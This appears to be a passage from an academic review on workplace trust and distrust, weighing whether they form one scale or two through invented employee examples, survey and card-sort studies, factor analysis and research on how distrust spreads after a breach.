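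The chance of a good result does not determine the chance of harm, so the manager needs two numbers to describe what he expects of each employee. He doesn't need a third, because the chance of a neutral result is whatever remains. This supports (b). He expects little good from either C or D, but he distrusts D because he expects D to do damage, whereas he has only low trust in C, whom he expects to be harmless.

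The distinction between low trust and distrust has practical consequences. Guo and colleagues point out that people who trust are liable to miss real misconduct, while people who distrust are liable to see misconduct that isn't there. They suggest that merely not trusting someone avoids the first error without adding to the second. A manager who keeps C away from the bank can't overlook her mistakes there, and he doesn't accuse her of anything. If he confused low trust with distrust, he might also investigate her.

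Employee B shows why a remedy for low trust may not cure distrust, as McKnight and Chervany argue about customers who avoid an online shop because they distrust it. If training turned all of B's neutral results into good ones, the expected value would rise only from −1.0 to −0.98, because neutral results were already rare. Cutting the chance of harm from 0.18 to 0.07, without raising the chance of success, would bring the expected value to 0.1 and make B worth sending.

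Harm here has to mean something bad for the person who relies on the employee, or for something he cares about. D'Cruz imagines a financier who has bought insurance that pays out when certain borrowers default. He believes the borrowers will break their commitments and doesn't rely on them to pay, but he would profit if they defaulted. D'Cruz asks whether this is distrust, and suggests that distrust may essentially be a defence against a threat. If so, expecting someone to fail is not enough for distrust, which is another reason to record harm separately from the absence of a good result.

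The same arithmetic counts against (c). The three chances must add up to 1, so the chance of a good result and the chance of harm cannot both be above 0.5. If a single act's good and harmful outcomes exclude each other, nobody can coherently have strong expectations of both.

A defender of the two-dimension view could set a lower bar for high distrust. With a 0.80 chance of success, sending someone to the bank stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm reaches 0.08, and B's chance of harm is more than twice that. The manager might well feel hopeful and seriously worried about sending B. But Lewicki, McAllister and Bies defined distrust as a *confident* negative expectation, and the manager is 82% sure that B will do no harm. Counting his worry as high distrust would mean measuring distrust by how much the danger matters to his decision instead of how strongly he expects it, which is a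 reasonable concept but different from theirs.

McKnight and Chervany accept even weaker evidence that trust and distrust coexist. They count it as a mixture of the two when a customer trusts an online shop to send her order but also looks for a phone number in case it doesn't. She might be 98% sure that the parcel will arrive. Looking for a phone number takes a minute, so even a small risk makes it worthwhile, as it did for the farmer who locked his cash box. Schoorman and colleagues also link precautions to attitudes, holding that verifying shows a lack of trust, but the customer's precaution by itself is weak evidence of what she expects.

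### How finely to divide a domain

The case for (c) is stronger when one act can be both good and harmful. The journalist who interviews a minister about a closed meeting may be 90% sure that he will tell her something true and important, and also 90% sure that he will slant it. These chances can add up to more than 100% because he can do both. She then has positive and negative expectations of the same conversation, and is confident in each.

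A critic who uses one scale for the minister's knowledge and another for his candour has to say when to stop dividing domains. If critics may divide a domain whenever trust and distrust seem to appear together in it, then by definition the two can never coexist within a domain, and no observation could count against the one-scale view.

Domains can sensibly be divided only so far. In practice, a separate domain is usually a task that one could hand over without the rest. The firm can leave the accounts with the bookkeeper and give the forecasts to somebody else. The journalist can't get the minister's knowledge without his slant, because both come in the same sentences, although she can try to correct for the slant afterwards. By this test the interview is one domain with two aspects, and a critic who wants a scale for each aspect has conceded that one scale per domain is sometimes too few.

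The journalist's two judgements are about ability and integrity, which Mayer and colleagues had already separated, so the missing scale need not measure distrust. A consultant might be skilled, truthful and indifferent to whether the client's business survives, and describing him properly would take three scales. Sorting these judgements into good and bad expectations is a simplification, much as a single scale is. People may actually simplify this way, but whether they do is a question about psychology that can't be settled with examples.

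### Expectations and willingness

The manager needs two numbers to describe his expectations of an employee, but only one to describe his willingness to send that employee to the bank. If a fifth employee, E, has a 0.60 chance of doing well and no chance of doing harm, her expected value is 0.6, the same as A's. Unless the manager particularly dislikes risk, he should be equally willing to send either of them, and a scale of willingness should give them the same score.

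This explains a good deal of the disagreement about (b). The manager is unwilling to send either C or D, so both are at zero on a scale of willingness, which has no room below zero for distrust. But he has very different expectations of the two, and Lewicki, McAllister and Bies define trust and distrust by expectations. Schoorman accepts that someone who defines trust this way could speak of negative expectations, but he would put them at the opposite end of the same scale. The example counts against him here, because A and B have the same chance of doing well but very different chances of doing harm, and a single score must leave out part of that description.

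Even unwillingness may come in more than one kind. McKnight and Chervany define a distrusting intention as being *against* depending on someone, with some certainty. A manager who hasn't been persuaded to send C to the bank might change his mind after one good reference, but he may have resolved never to send D. Schoorman and colleagues can reply that the difference lies in what he believes about the two employees, and they have always insisted on keeping trust separate from the beliefs that produce it. That is a fair reply, but it means that their model also needs to include the expectation of harm, if not in trust itself then among the beliefs that lead to it. The two sides then disagree less about what goes on in the manager's mind than about which part of it to call distrust.

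In *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science*, published in the same journal issue as the two-dimension model, Bigley and Pearce (1998) argue that researchers need to worry about conflicting definitions only when the definitions address the same problem. They would replace the question "What is trust?" with "Which trust and when?" A manager choosing whom to send to the bank can decide by how willing he is to rely on each person. If he wants to know what would make B or C fit to send, he has to look at what he expects of each, because B needs to become less dangerous and C more useful.

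Part of the dispute remains. When Schoorman and colleagues say that a separate concept of distrust adds little, they imply that managers can do without it for the second problem as well. That would be correct if whatever led a manager to expect more good from an employee nearly always led him to expect less harm from her too. The invented employees show that the two expectations can vary separately, but not how often this happens in real offices.

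### Trusting or distrusting a person as a whole

Everyone in the debate so far assumes that trust and distrust are specific to domains. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton, who compare trust with love and friendship, reject this assumption, and they go further with distrust than with trust. People say that they trust someone to do something, but D'Cruz reports Domenicucci and Holton's observation that nobody speaks of distrusting someone to do something, because we simply distrust the person.

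If they are right, the one-scale reply has a problem. The professor distrusts her colleague as a person, rather than separately as a researcher and as a teacher, and a set of scales for separate domains has no place to record that. The management scholars Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth defined distrust similarly in 1993. According to Bigley and Pearce, Sitkin and Roth tied trust to competence at a specific task, and distrust to a belief that someone's values will lead him to approach all situations unacceptably. On that definition even (a) is in doubt, because distrust could not be limited to one domain.

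The argument from grammar is weak for the same reason as the argument from dictionaries. English speakers do say they distrust a man's figures, or distrust him with money, even if they may not say they distrust him to do the accounts. Philosophers have also described distrust about particular conduct. D'Cruz discusses Meena Krishnamurthy's account of Martin Luther King, who distrusted white moderates because he was confident they would not, on their own, act as justice required. She reads King as thinking that they had the right reasons to act but that fear and inertia kept them passive.

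On the other hand, D'Cruz doubts that distrust always concerns a particular act. A patient may distrust a doctor because the doctor seems generally inattentive, or too easily influenced by drug companies, without expecting her to fail in any specific duty. He suggests treating distrust as directed at a person *in a domain*, which is broader than a single act and narrower than the whole person. He had already argued in *Trust within Limits* that trust in a domain is the basic kind of trust. The one-scale reply requires trust and distrust to have this structure, but D'Cruz does not accept that a lack of trust is distrust, and he thinks that distrust is harder than trust to keep within a domain.

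In *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, Faulkner also treats trust in a person as more basic than trust to do something. His later work, which D'Cruz discusses, bears on (b). Faulkner concludes there that if trust in a person is a background attitude we take for granted, then someone who loses it is left with distrust, not merely a lack of trust.

This is plausible after a betrayal. But D'Cruz replies that people can lose trust in other ways. Suppose you learn that a colleague was reliable for years only because he had no other option. His past reliability no longer gives you a reason to trust him, but you have no evidence that he would have behaved badly, so you may reasonably become undecided. D'Cruz seems right, so low trust differs from distrust even when you are judging a person as a whole.

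People at work seem to need overall judgements of each other. Guo and colleagues think people probably form both domain-specific judgements and broader summary judgements of how much they trust and distrust someone. Suppose the firm is considering the bookkeeper for finance director. Most of the duties would be new to her, so the manager has no scale for them yet. Schoorman and colleagues can say that he should judge her ability afresh for each duty and carry over what he knows about her benevolence and integrity. This is sensible, but their model then contains a judgement of the whole person as well as judgements for each domain.

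An overall judgement is difficult when the record is mixed. Suppose a bookkeeper has kept honest accounts for years but inflated her forecasts when a bonus depended on them. A middling score for integrity would hide this, whereas separate overall ratings for trust and distrust would at least show that there was some reason to distrust her. To decide whether to trust her in a new post, though, her employer would still have to consider each domain separately and ask what she stood to gain in it.

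## What studies of employees have found

Researchers have mainly used questionnaires, and in one study a pack of cards, to find out how often people at work both trust and distrust the same colleague. Their results matter most for two claims about trust within a single domain: (b) that low trust differs from distrust, and (c) that high trust and high distrust can coexist. Both sides already accept (a), that people can trust a colleague in one domain and distrust them in another.

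### Sorting cards at two English councils

Saunders and colleagues designed their study to directly test the four combinations of high or low trust with high or low distrust. They studied employees at two councils that were reorganising. A county council with about 4,400 staff had avoided compulsory redundancies and kept people informed with a weekly newsletter. A district council with about 600 staff had made compulsory redundancies and told its employees little. The researchers expected to find a lot of trust at the county council and a lot of distrust at the district council.

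Each employee received 49 cards with a feeling written on each, and put aside those they did not feel about the changes at work. From the rest they picked those they felt strongly, and then the three they felt most strongly. One card read "trusting" and another "distrustful". Twelve more came from the lists of feelings and behaviour that Lewicki, McAllister and Bies drew up in 1998. The other 35, such as "cheerful" and "under pressure", kept the study's purpose from being obvious, and the researchers did not mention trust beforehand. They then interviewed each employee for about an hour about the choices.

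The table shows how 56 employees sorted the two main cards. "Strong" combines the top two levels, and "weak" means that the employee had the feeling on the card to some extent.

| | No distrust | Weak distrust | Strong distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trust | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak trust | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| No trust | 11 | 11 | 7 |

Nobody felt both strong trust and strong distrust, and only one person felt both at all. This counts against the suggestion that high trust with high distrust may be the most common state in complex working relationships. Eleven people felt neither, which doesn't fit a scale on which the absence of trust is distrust. One of them, a middle manager, expected either a better job or redundancy with a pension and was happy with either, so he had little to lose and little reason to trust or distrust anybody. The study therefore supports (b) and gives (c) almost no support.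 A single scale with a neutral middle, which is roughly D'Cruz's position, fits 55 of the 56 employees.

The interviews add some support for (b), because distrust and a lack of trust often had different causes. Employees who distrusted their managers tended to describe dishonesty, injustice or harm, while those who only lacked trust more often doubted the leaders' competence. Four of the seven strongly distrustful employees did not feel fearful. One of them expected to lose his job but thought his redundancy pay would last until he found another.

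The one employee who felt both trust and distrust was a manager at the district council. She thought it had handled redundancies fairly and kept them to a minimum, but that senior people sometimes withheld information. Saunders and colleagues say that her case supports Lewicki if managing change is one domain, and Schoorman if redundancies and communication are two. A council could assign redundancies and communication to different managers, so they seem better described as two domains, which would support Schoorman.

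The researchers began with 64 employees and excluded eight whose trust or distrust had several targets. One of the eight complained that their immediate manager was dishonest and, separately, that the organisation did not care. The exclusion was reasonable because including these employees would have mixed up feelings about different parties. It probably hid little ambivalence, since four of the eight had several targets for their trust and the other four for their distrust.

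A more serious limitation is that few of the remaining employees had a particular person in mind. Most of those who felt trust or distrust directed it at the organisation, senior management or colleagues in general. Only seven directed it at an individual, including the manager who felt both towards her line manager, and seven is far too few to estimate a rate of ambivalence. The two-dimension model predicts ambivalence between individuals who deal with each other over many things, but the card sort contains very few such relationships.

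Results for the other cards were more mixed. Nine of the 18 employees who felt distrust without trust also chose "hopeful", and seven of the 16 with weak trust and no distrust chose "sceptical". In the 1998 model, hope goes with high trust and scepticism with high distrust, so these choices might be signs that trust and distrust coexist. The feelings may also concern different things. One distrustful administrator, for example, was hopeful about the challenge of her new role and sceptical about whether the reorganisation would work.

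(Anyone who consults the accepted manuscript should know that it mislabels the two high-distrust cells in its introduction, and one of them again in a heading. The counts above come from its table of results, which is clear.)

### Rating the same colleague on two scales

Ambivalence looks much more common in *The Development and Validation of an Interpersonal Distrust Scale* (Min and Zickar, 2022). Min and Zickar asked 279 American undergraduates, about half of whom had a job or internship, whether they had ever trusted and distrusted the same person at the same time, and 78% said yes. As the article reports it, the question was not limited to a single domain or to strong feelings. A student who trusts her flatmate with secrets but not with the rent could answer yes, so the figure supports (a) but does not settle (c).

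Min and Zickar then built a questionnaire by writing 141 statements about distrusting someone at work and cutting them to fifteen, five each on feelings, beliefs and intentions. Their concept of distrust is broader than the one in the 1998 model because it includes negative emotion and an intention to protect oneself as well as the expectation of harm. To measure trust, they used an existing scale by Daniel McAllister, who helped develop that model. Its statements include "This person approaches his/her job with professionalism and dedication."

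Researchers gave separate questionnaires on trust and distrust to 770 full-time workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The two sets of ratings correlated at −0.32. If trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale, and the questionnaires measured it perfectly, the correlation would be −1.

However, these workers seem to have been rating people they distrusted. On scales from 1 to 7, they averaged 2.84 for trust and 5.32 for distrust. Min and Zickar had told an earlier sample to think of someone they distrusted at work, but the article's main text does not include the second sample's instructions. If nearly everyone rated a distrusted colleague, the ratings left out most of the range of trust and distrust, which weakens the correlation between the two. Height and weight, for example, are closely related among adults in general but less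 so among people who are all between 180 and 185 cm tall.

A later sample avoids most of this problem. Min and Zickar asked workers to name people they dealt with every week, whatever their opinion of those people, and followed 370 of the workers through three surveys two weeks apart. The average was now 5.34 for trust and 2.50 for distrust. The correlation between the two was −0.61, or −0.62 after correcting for measurement error.

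The narrower range can explain a good part of the difference between the two samples. If *r* is the correlation in the wider sample, and *u* is the spread of distrust ratings in the narrower sample divided by their spread in the wider one, the standard formula for the correlation to expect in the narrower sample is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

The standard deviations were 0.98 and 1.55, so *u* is 0.63 and *r*′ is about −0.44. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions, such as a straight-line relationship, but it suggests that more than half of the correlation's weakening from −0.61 to −0.32 comes from whom people were rating. The −0.61 is therefore the better estimate for ordinary colleagues.

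### What a moderate correlation means

A correlation of −0.61 is well short of −1, and Min and Zickar conclude that trust and distrust are distinct, but it does not follow that people often feel both. In *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024) describe what each model predicts when each person's trust and distrust ratings are plotted as a point on a graph. If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale with no neutral state, the points should lie along a diagonal and the correlation should be close to −1. If the scale has a neutral middle, anyone who feels some trust feels no distrust and vice versa, so the points should lie along the two axes and the correlation should be moderate to strong. If trust and distrust are separate dimensions, points can appear anywhere, including where both ratings are high, and the correlation should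 be weak or absent.

By these standards, −0.61 fits a neutral middle at least as well as it fits separate dimensions. If trust and distrust are each counted as simply present or absent in the card sort, 1 council employee felt both, 26 felt only trust, 18 felt only distrust and 11 felt neither. The correlation between the two in that table is −0.62, almost the same as in the sample of 370 workers. So a correlation of this size can arise when hardly anyone is ambivalent, as long as enough people feel neither trust nor distrust. The −0.61 correlation is therefore evidence for (b), but little evidence either way on (c).

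Verhoest and colleagues applied their tests to 752 professionals in nine countries, including politicians, civil servants and managers at regulated firms. The respondents rated agencies that regulate finance, food safety or data protection. Some reported both high trust and high distrust, and the negative correlation between the two was limited. Respondents' views of an agency's trustworthiness correlated strongly with their trust in it, but weakly or not at all with their distrust.

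This looks like the strongest survey evidence for (c), but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers measured distrust with a single new question. If many people misunderstood it or answered carelessly, the answers would correlate weakly with everything else, including trust and trustworthiness. Second, Verhoest and colleagues define trust as willingness to accept vulnerability and distrust as refusal to accept it, and nobody can coherently be both willing and unwilling to accept the same vulnerability. A food company might, however, trust its regulator to inspect factories competently and distrust it with commercial secrets, which would be another case of (a).

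By contrast, Capiola, Alarcon and colleagues (2022) concluded from an experiment, reported in *The Same or Different?*, that one continuum is enough to describe trust and distrust. Participants completed measures of both before and after playing a trust game, in which a player typically decides how much money to risk on a partner who may not repay it. The researchers randomly assigned players to experience trusting or distrusting behaviour over several rounds. The two measures correlated highly, and the treatment had similar effects on both.

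A randomised experiment is better than a survey at showing what changes an attitude, and here the same events moved trust and distrust together. But a player in a game has only one thing to judge, and Lewicki had criticised early trust experiments for being this narrow. His model allows for high trust with low distrust, or the reverse, when there is a single facet and all the evidence points in one direction. The experiment shows that a single scale works well in such cases. It did not test mixed cases, such as a bookkeeper who keeps accurate accounts but inflates her forecasts.

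### Factor analysis and the problem of wording

Min and Zickar also used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many answers by a smaller number of underlying quantities, called factors. For example, workers who agree that a colleague is dedicated may tend to agree that he is careful, and one factor, such as a good opinion of his work, could account for both answers. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which statements belong to which factor, then checks how well that grouping reproduces the actual correlations. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.90.

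Separate factors for trust and distrust described the 770 workers' answers better than combined ones. A model with three factors for distrust and two for trust had a fit index of 0.94. The index fell to 0.68 when Min and Zickar combined the feelings in distrust and trust into one factor, and to 0.78 when they combined the beliefs instead.

That is a fairly easy test to pass, though. The same method also favoured separate factors for the beliefs and the intentions within distrust, although the two correlated at 0.87 and few people would call expecting harm from a colleague and planning to avoid him independent attitudes. The two main scales also cover different subjects. McAllister's scale covers professionalism and freely sharing ideas and hopes, while the distrust scale covers expecting harm and keeping one's distance. A surgeon can be highly professional and cruel to her junior staff, and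 her ratings on the two scales would diverge because they cover different qualities.

Mixing favourably and unfavourably worded statements causes another difficulty. People differ in how readily they agree with statements regardless of content, and some skim a questionnaire and miss a "not". Answers to the favourable statements then correlate with each other more strongly than their content justifies, as do answers to the unfavourable ones. A factor analysis can therefore find two factors when people hold only one attitude, because the way they answer questionnaires produces the second.

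Suppose that each worker has a single level of trust, *t*, and a tendency to agree, *a*, which raises all his ratings by the same amount. He rates "my colleague is honest" at *t* + *a* and "my colleague is dishonest" at 8 − *t* + *a*. If trust and the tendency to agree are unrelated, and their variances are *V*ₜ and *V*ₐ, the correlation between the two ratings is

−(*V*ₜ − *V*ₐ) / (*V*ₜ + *V*ₐ).

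If trust and distrust are one attitude and people do not differ in their tendency to agree with statements, trust and distrust scores have a correlation of −1. If the variance in that tendency is a quarter of the variance in trust, the correlation is −0.75/1.25, or −0.6. A single attitude combined with a moderate tendency to agree could therefore produce the correlation that Min and Zickar found. Adding more statements does not remove this effect, because the tendency affects answers to all of them. Min and Zickar's correction for measurement error does not remove it either, because it adjusts for random slips and passing moods but not for a stable tendency.

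The usual remedy is to put favourable and unfavourable statements on both scales and include a factor for wording in the statistical model. McAllister's trust scale contained a reversed statement, which said that people who knew more about the colleague would be more concerned and monitor his performance more closely. Min and Zickar dropped it because it had almost no correlation with the other trust statements (−0.03), even after they reversed its scores. Dropping such a statement is good practice for making a consistent scale, but it left only favourable statements on the trust scale and only unfavourable ones on the distrust scale, so the analysis cannot separate wording from attitude. Min and Zickar do not report a test for the effect of wording.

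The card sort has less of a problem here. Someone who picks few cards of any kind might appear neither trusting nor distrustful, but seven of the eleven employees in that group picked "hopeful" and seven picked "confident". They were apparently willing to report feelings but did not choose trust or distrust, so the small study of 56 people is in some ways better evidence for (b) than the large questionnaires.

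### Does distrust predict anything that trust does not?

If trust and distrust are separate, each should help to predict behaviour that the other doesn't. Two weeks after the second round of ratings, Min and Zickar asked the 370 workers how they had treated the colleagues they rated. Trust alone explained about 1% of the variation in how often workers reported mistreating the colleague, for instance by making fun of them, while trust and distrust together explained 32%. Helping was more strongly correlated with trust (0.45) than with distrust (−0.19). This resembles Herzberg's theory that job satisfaction and dissatisfaction have different causes.

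Min and Zickar suggest that a firm with a limited budget could cut mistreatment more efficiently by reducing distrust than by building trust. Contrary to their prediction, trust was more closely related than distrust to risk-taking, such as sharing sensitive information with the colleague. In a separate survey of 455 healthcare workers, distrust had a correlation of only 0.12 with abusive behaviour, compared with its correlation of 0.51 with mistreatment in the sample of 370.

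Wildman, Thayer and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal trust and distrust at work*, developed another pair of scales based directly on the 1998 model. In four studies of people at work, they found that trust and distrust were distinguishable attitudes that related differently to other variables. Distrust of a supervisor helped predict emotional exhaustion and counterproductive behaviour even after they took trust into account.

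If adding a measure of distrust to a measure of trust improves prediction, this does not by itself show that the two are separate attitudes. Two imperfect measures of the same thing usually predict better together than either does alone because their errors partly cancel, just as averaging the readings from two imprecise scales gives a better estimate of a person's weight. To show that distrust is a separate attitude, a study must find that measuring it adds more than a second measure of trust would, or adds something different in kind.

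The mistreatment result in Min and Zickar passes that test, since two measures of one attitude should predict mistreatment about equally well, and one of these barely predicted it. Oddly, among workers with the same level of distrust, those who trusted the colleague more reported mistreating him more, and the statistical model predicted the most mistreatment among workers high on both. Perhaps people mistreat colleagues most when they distrust them but also depend on them. A few respondents who agree with nearly everything, including statements about their own bad behaviour, could also produce this pattern. Min and Zickar removed people who failed more than one of twelve attention checks, which would catch careless clicking but not a general tendency to agree.

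All of this is evidence about (b). Even if distrust predicts mistreatment and trust predicts helping, it may be that no one feels both strong trust and strong distrust towards the same colleague about the same task.

### Evidence from brain scans

Supporters of separate dimensions often cite a brain-imaging study that Angelika Dimoka published in 2010. As Min and Zickar describe it, participants looked at profiles of sellers who seemed to deserve different amounts of trust or distrust. Trust coincided with activity in brain areas linked to anticipating rewards, predicting what others will do and calculating uncertainty, while distrust coincided with activity in areas linked to intense negative emotion and fear of loss. Moody, Lowry and Galletta (2015), in *It's Complicated*, report that in Dimoka's study of online auctions, only the components of distrust significantly predicted how much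 extra buyers would pay a seller.

This is some evidence that trust and distrust involve different mental processes, but it does not show that they need separate scales. The different emotions that go with them don't show that either. Most brain areas also have more than one function, so activity in an area associated with fear of loss does not prove that the person was afraid.

Separate processes make it possible for trust and distrust to be active at the same time. To support (c), though, a scan would have to show both patterns at full strength in response to one seller and one aspect of the sale. If one seller profile produces the first pattern and a different profile produces the second, a single scale with different reactions at its two ends explains the result just as well.

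### How many people are ambivalent?

Researchers can also measure ambivalence directly. A formula common in research on attitudes is

(*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|,

where *P* is the strength of someone's positive attitude and *N* the strength of the negative one. The first part is larger when the attitudes are strong, and the second subtracts the gap between them. On scales from 1 to 7, a manager who rates his trust in a colleague at 6 and his distrust at 5 scores 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. If he rates them at 6 and 1, he scores 3.5 − 5 = −1.5. If he rates both at 2, he scores 2 − 0 = 2.

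The last result shows a drawback of the formula, which gives a manager with hardly any opinion of a colleague a higher ambivalence score than one who firmly trusts him. This happens because the score rises when the two ratings are close together as well as when they are high. Ratings of 4 and 4 score 4, almost as much as 6 and 5, although someone who ticks the middle of every scale may have no view. Anyone who uses the formula to find the fourth cell also needs to check that both ratings are high.

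The formula gives 3.92 − 2.84, or about 1.1, when applied to the average ratings of Min and Zickar's 370 workers. The average of the workers' individual scores cannot be higher than this, because the average gap between the two ratings is at least as large as the gap between the two averages. On average, then, these workers were less ambivalent about a weekly contact than the manager who rated both at 2, though some individuals may still have been strongly ambivalent.

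Although 78% of students said that they had trusted and distrusted the same person at once, and only one council employee in 56 did, both figures could be right. The students were answering about everyone they had ever known, while the employees described their feelings at one moment about one set of changes. Even if only one relationship in 56 were mixed, independently of the others, a person who had had 84 relationships would have about a 78% chance of having had at least one mixed one. Most students have probably known that many relatives, friends, teachers and classmates. The employees' figure is closer to what a firm needs to know about its staff today.

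The tasks also encourage different answers. Employees who put "trusting" on one pile can see "distrustful" in front of them and may feel that choosing both would be inconsistent. Those filling in a questionnaire rate 25 statements one at a time, so they can agree that a colleague is dedicated and that they want to keep away from him, without having to reconcile the two answers or decide whether they trust him.

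Moody and colleagues, who studied 521 experienced online shoppers, offer an explanation of how these answers fit together. They argue that positive and negative attitudes to a seller can coexist, but a single belief about one thing is either positive or negative. A shopper holds many such beliefs but has to reduce them to one judgement when deciding whether to buy, and the worst belief may dominate. For example, a vendor that sends the right item to the right address by the right method does not seem mostly competent if the item arrives broken because of careless packing. If employees do the same, they will express mixed beliefs when asked about separate qualities, but their responses to the "trusting" and "distrustful" cards will reflect their overall judgement, in which either trust or distrust usually dominates.

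Moody and colleagues also found that ambivalence slightly increased shoppers' intentions to use a website. This seems surprising, but it suggests that people with mixed attitudes may go ahead anyway. However, shoppers buying a packet of batteries in an experiment are in a different position from colleagues who work together for years.

Wildman and colleagues conclude that employees can be ambivalent, holding positive and negative attitudes toward the same person. They also found that both trust and distrust have separate parts for competence and intent. An employee who trusts his supervisor's competence and distrusts her intentions is ambivalent about her, but a critic could still describe his attitude with one scale for competence and another for intent, each running from distrust to trust.

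A stricter test of (c) would name the task as well as the person. The manager would rate how much good and how much harm he expected from this bookkeeper's next sales forecast, using favourable and unfavourable statements about each, and then do the same for her accounts. If many managers gave high ratings for both good and harm on the same task, using one scale per domain would be hard to defend. If the high ratings for good and harm were almost always for different tasks, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis would have been right about how people at work combine trust with distrust, even though low trust and distrust differ.

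## When distrust stays in one domain and when it spreads

Both sides accept that a manager can trust his bookkeeper's accounts while distrusting her forecasts. He can keep doing both only if his reason for distrusting the forecasts gives him little reason to doubt the accounts. Suppose he learns either that the formulas in her spreadsheets break when anyone adds a row, or that she has claimed £60 for a client dinner that never took place. The false claim is more likely to make him recheck the accounts, the petty cash and her sick leave, even though the spreadsheets may have cost the firm far more than £60.

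### Doubts about reliability and doubts about values

Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, distinguish between task-specific reliability, or how dependably someone does a particular job, and value congruence, or how well her values fit those of her colleagues. A doubt about her values reaches further than a doubt about her reliability, because it concerns anything she might do where those values matter, not just the job she did badly. As Guo and colleagues summarise the theory, a failure confined to one task violates trust, whereas distrust arises when someone violates fundamental values and so seems less trustworthy in many contexts. The theory is more useful as a prediction about which doubts will spread than as a definition of distrust, because such a definition would rule out distrust in a single domain.

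Organisations that lack trust often adopt formal rules and contracts, then find that trust does not return. Sitkin and Roth argue that this happens because rules address concerns about reliability but not concerns about values. If the manager gives the bookkeeper a template with locked formulas, her spreadsheets stop breaking and he stops worrying about them. If he makes her attach a receipt to every claim, her claims may become accurate, but he can still think that she would cheat wherever nobody asks for a receipt. Guo and colleagues add that rules can make this kind of distrust worse, because they tend to make people feel more distant from each other. However, rules have purposes besides restoring trust. The receipts may stop claims for dinners that never happened, even if the manager's opinion of her never recovers.

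Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, distinguishes the controlling and coordinating functions of contracts. A clause that sets a penalty for late delivery is mainly controlling, and one that names the person to call about a delay is mainly coordinating. Coordinating clauses seem much less likely to offend, so the effect of formal rules on distrust may depend on which kind an organisation uses.

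Sitkin and Roth illustrate their theory with organisations' responses to employees with HIV/AIDS. If the distinction applies here, a procedure for cleaning up blood could reassure a colleague worried about giving first aid, but it would do nothing for one who disapproved of how he imagined the employee had caught the virus. The second colleague's distrust might extend to everything the employee did, without good reason. Distrust based on values can therefore spread widely because of prejudice as well as evidence.

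### What one act reveals about character

A manager learns more about an employee's honesty from one false expense claim than from many true ones. The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed an explanation in 1979, which *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) applies to how people react to a breach of trust. People tend to believe that an honest person is honest in every situation, while a dishonest person is honest or dishonest depending on what she can gain. They therefore take a dishonest act as a sign of a dishonest person, but an honest act could come from either. With ability, a success reveals more than a failure, because people assume that a skilled person can do badly if she is tired or not trying, but an unskilled person cannot do well at something beyond her skill. Kim and colleagues give the example of a batter, whom people still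 see as a home run hitter after he later strikes out, and an embezzler, whom people still see as an embezzler however long she goes without stealing again.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose that honest employees make a false claim 1% of the time when they could gain by it, and dishonest employees 30% of the time. A false claim is then 30 times as likely to come from a dishonest employee, while a true claim is only about 1.4 times (0.99/0.70) as likely to come from an honest one. If the claims are independent evidence, these ratios multiply. It takes about ten factors of 1.4 to exceed 30, so about ten true claims are needed to cancel out one false one.

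Even this assumes that she could have gained by lying each time. If employees have to attach receipts, honest and dishonest ones will both submit true claims, so the manager learns almost nothing about her honesty from hers. He learns equally little from her accurate forecasts once the firm has ended her sales bonus.

For ability, how much a success or failure reveals depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a skilled bookkeeper gets a difficult set of group accounts right 70% of the time, and an unskilled one 5% of the time. A success is then 14 times as likely from the skilled bookkeeper, while a failure is only about 3 times as likely from the unskilled one, so one success outweighs two failures. But if skilled bookkeepers add up a column correctly 99.9% of the time and unskilled ones 95%, a mistake is 50 times as likely from an unskilled bookkeeper, and a correct total is almost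 no evidence either way. A manager should therefore worry more about an elementary mistake than about a failure at something difficult.

Distrust spreads to other tasks only if the manager also believes that the same honesty governs the bookkeeper's other work. Suppose he initially thought there was a 5% chance that she was dishonest. By the figures above, one false claim raises that to about 61%. If he thinks of honesty as a single trait, his estimate of the chance that she would falsify the accounts when she could gain by it rises from about 2.5% to 19%. If he thinks she pads her expenses only because everyone at her last firm did, that estimate hardly changes. Skill in building spreadsheets seems less general than honesty, which is probably why a broken formula would not make most people doubt her knowledge of tax law.

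A 19% chance gives the manager reason to worry about the accounts, but he does not yet distrust them in the strict sense, because distrust is a confident expectation of harm. He has less reason to worry about work in which she has nothing to gain by lying, such as filing bank statements, so the evidence would not justify distrusting everything she does.

### The accountant who filed a false return

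Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter told the candidate that people at her last firm had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The table shows the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

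| Accusation and response | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to hire | Responsibility they would give her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apologised | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 | 3.04 |
| Ignorance, denied it | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 | 3.04 |
| Intent, apologised | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.08 |
| Intent, denied it | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.55 |

An apology helped the candidate more than a denial when she was accused of ignorance, but less when she was accused of acting intentionally. Kim and colleagues had predicted this because admitting a dishonest act reveals much more about someone than admitting a mistake. Their explanation also implies that students who heard her apologise for ignorance would expect her to be more competent in future, but her competence rating was hardly any higher than when she denied it. The apology mainly raised her integrity rating, perhaps simply because the students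 gave her credit for owning up.

The results give less support to the idea that doubts about integrity spread. Students who heard the candidate admit to deliberate falsification still thought her highly competent. They were less willing to hire her than the candidate who admitted ignorance, but when told to assume they had hired her, they gave her about as much responsibility as the other candidate. Responsibility here meant training junior staff, handling important clients and working autonomously. One reason may be that ignorance of tax rules affects most of a tax accountant's job.

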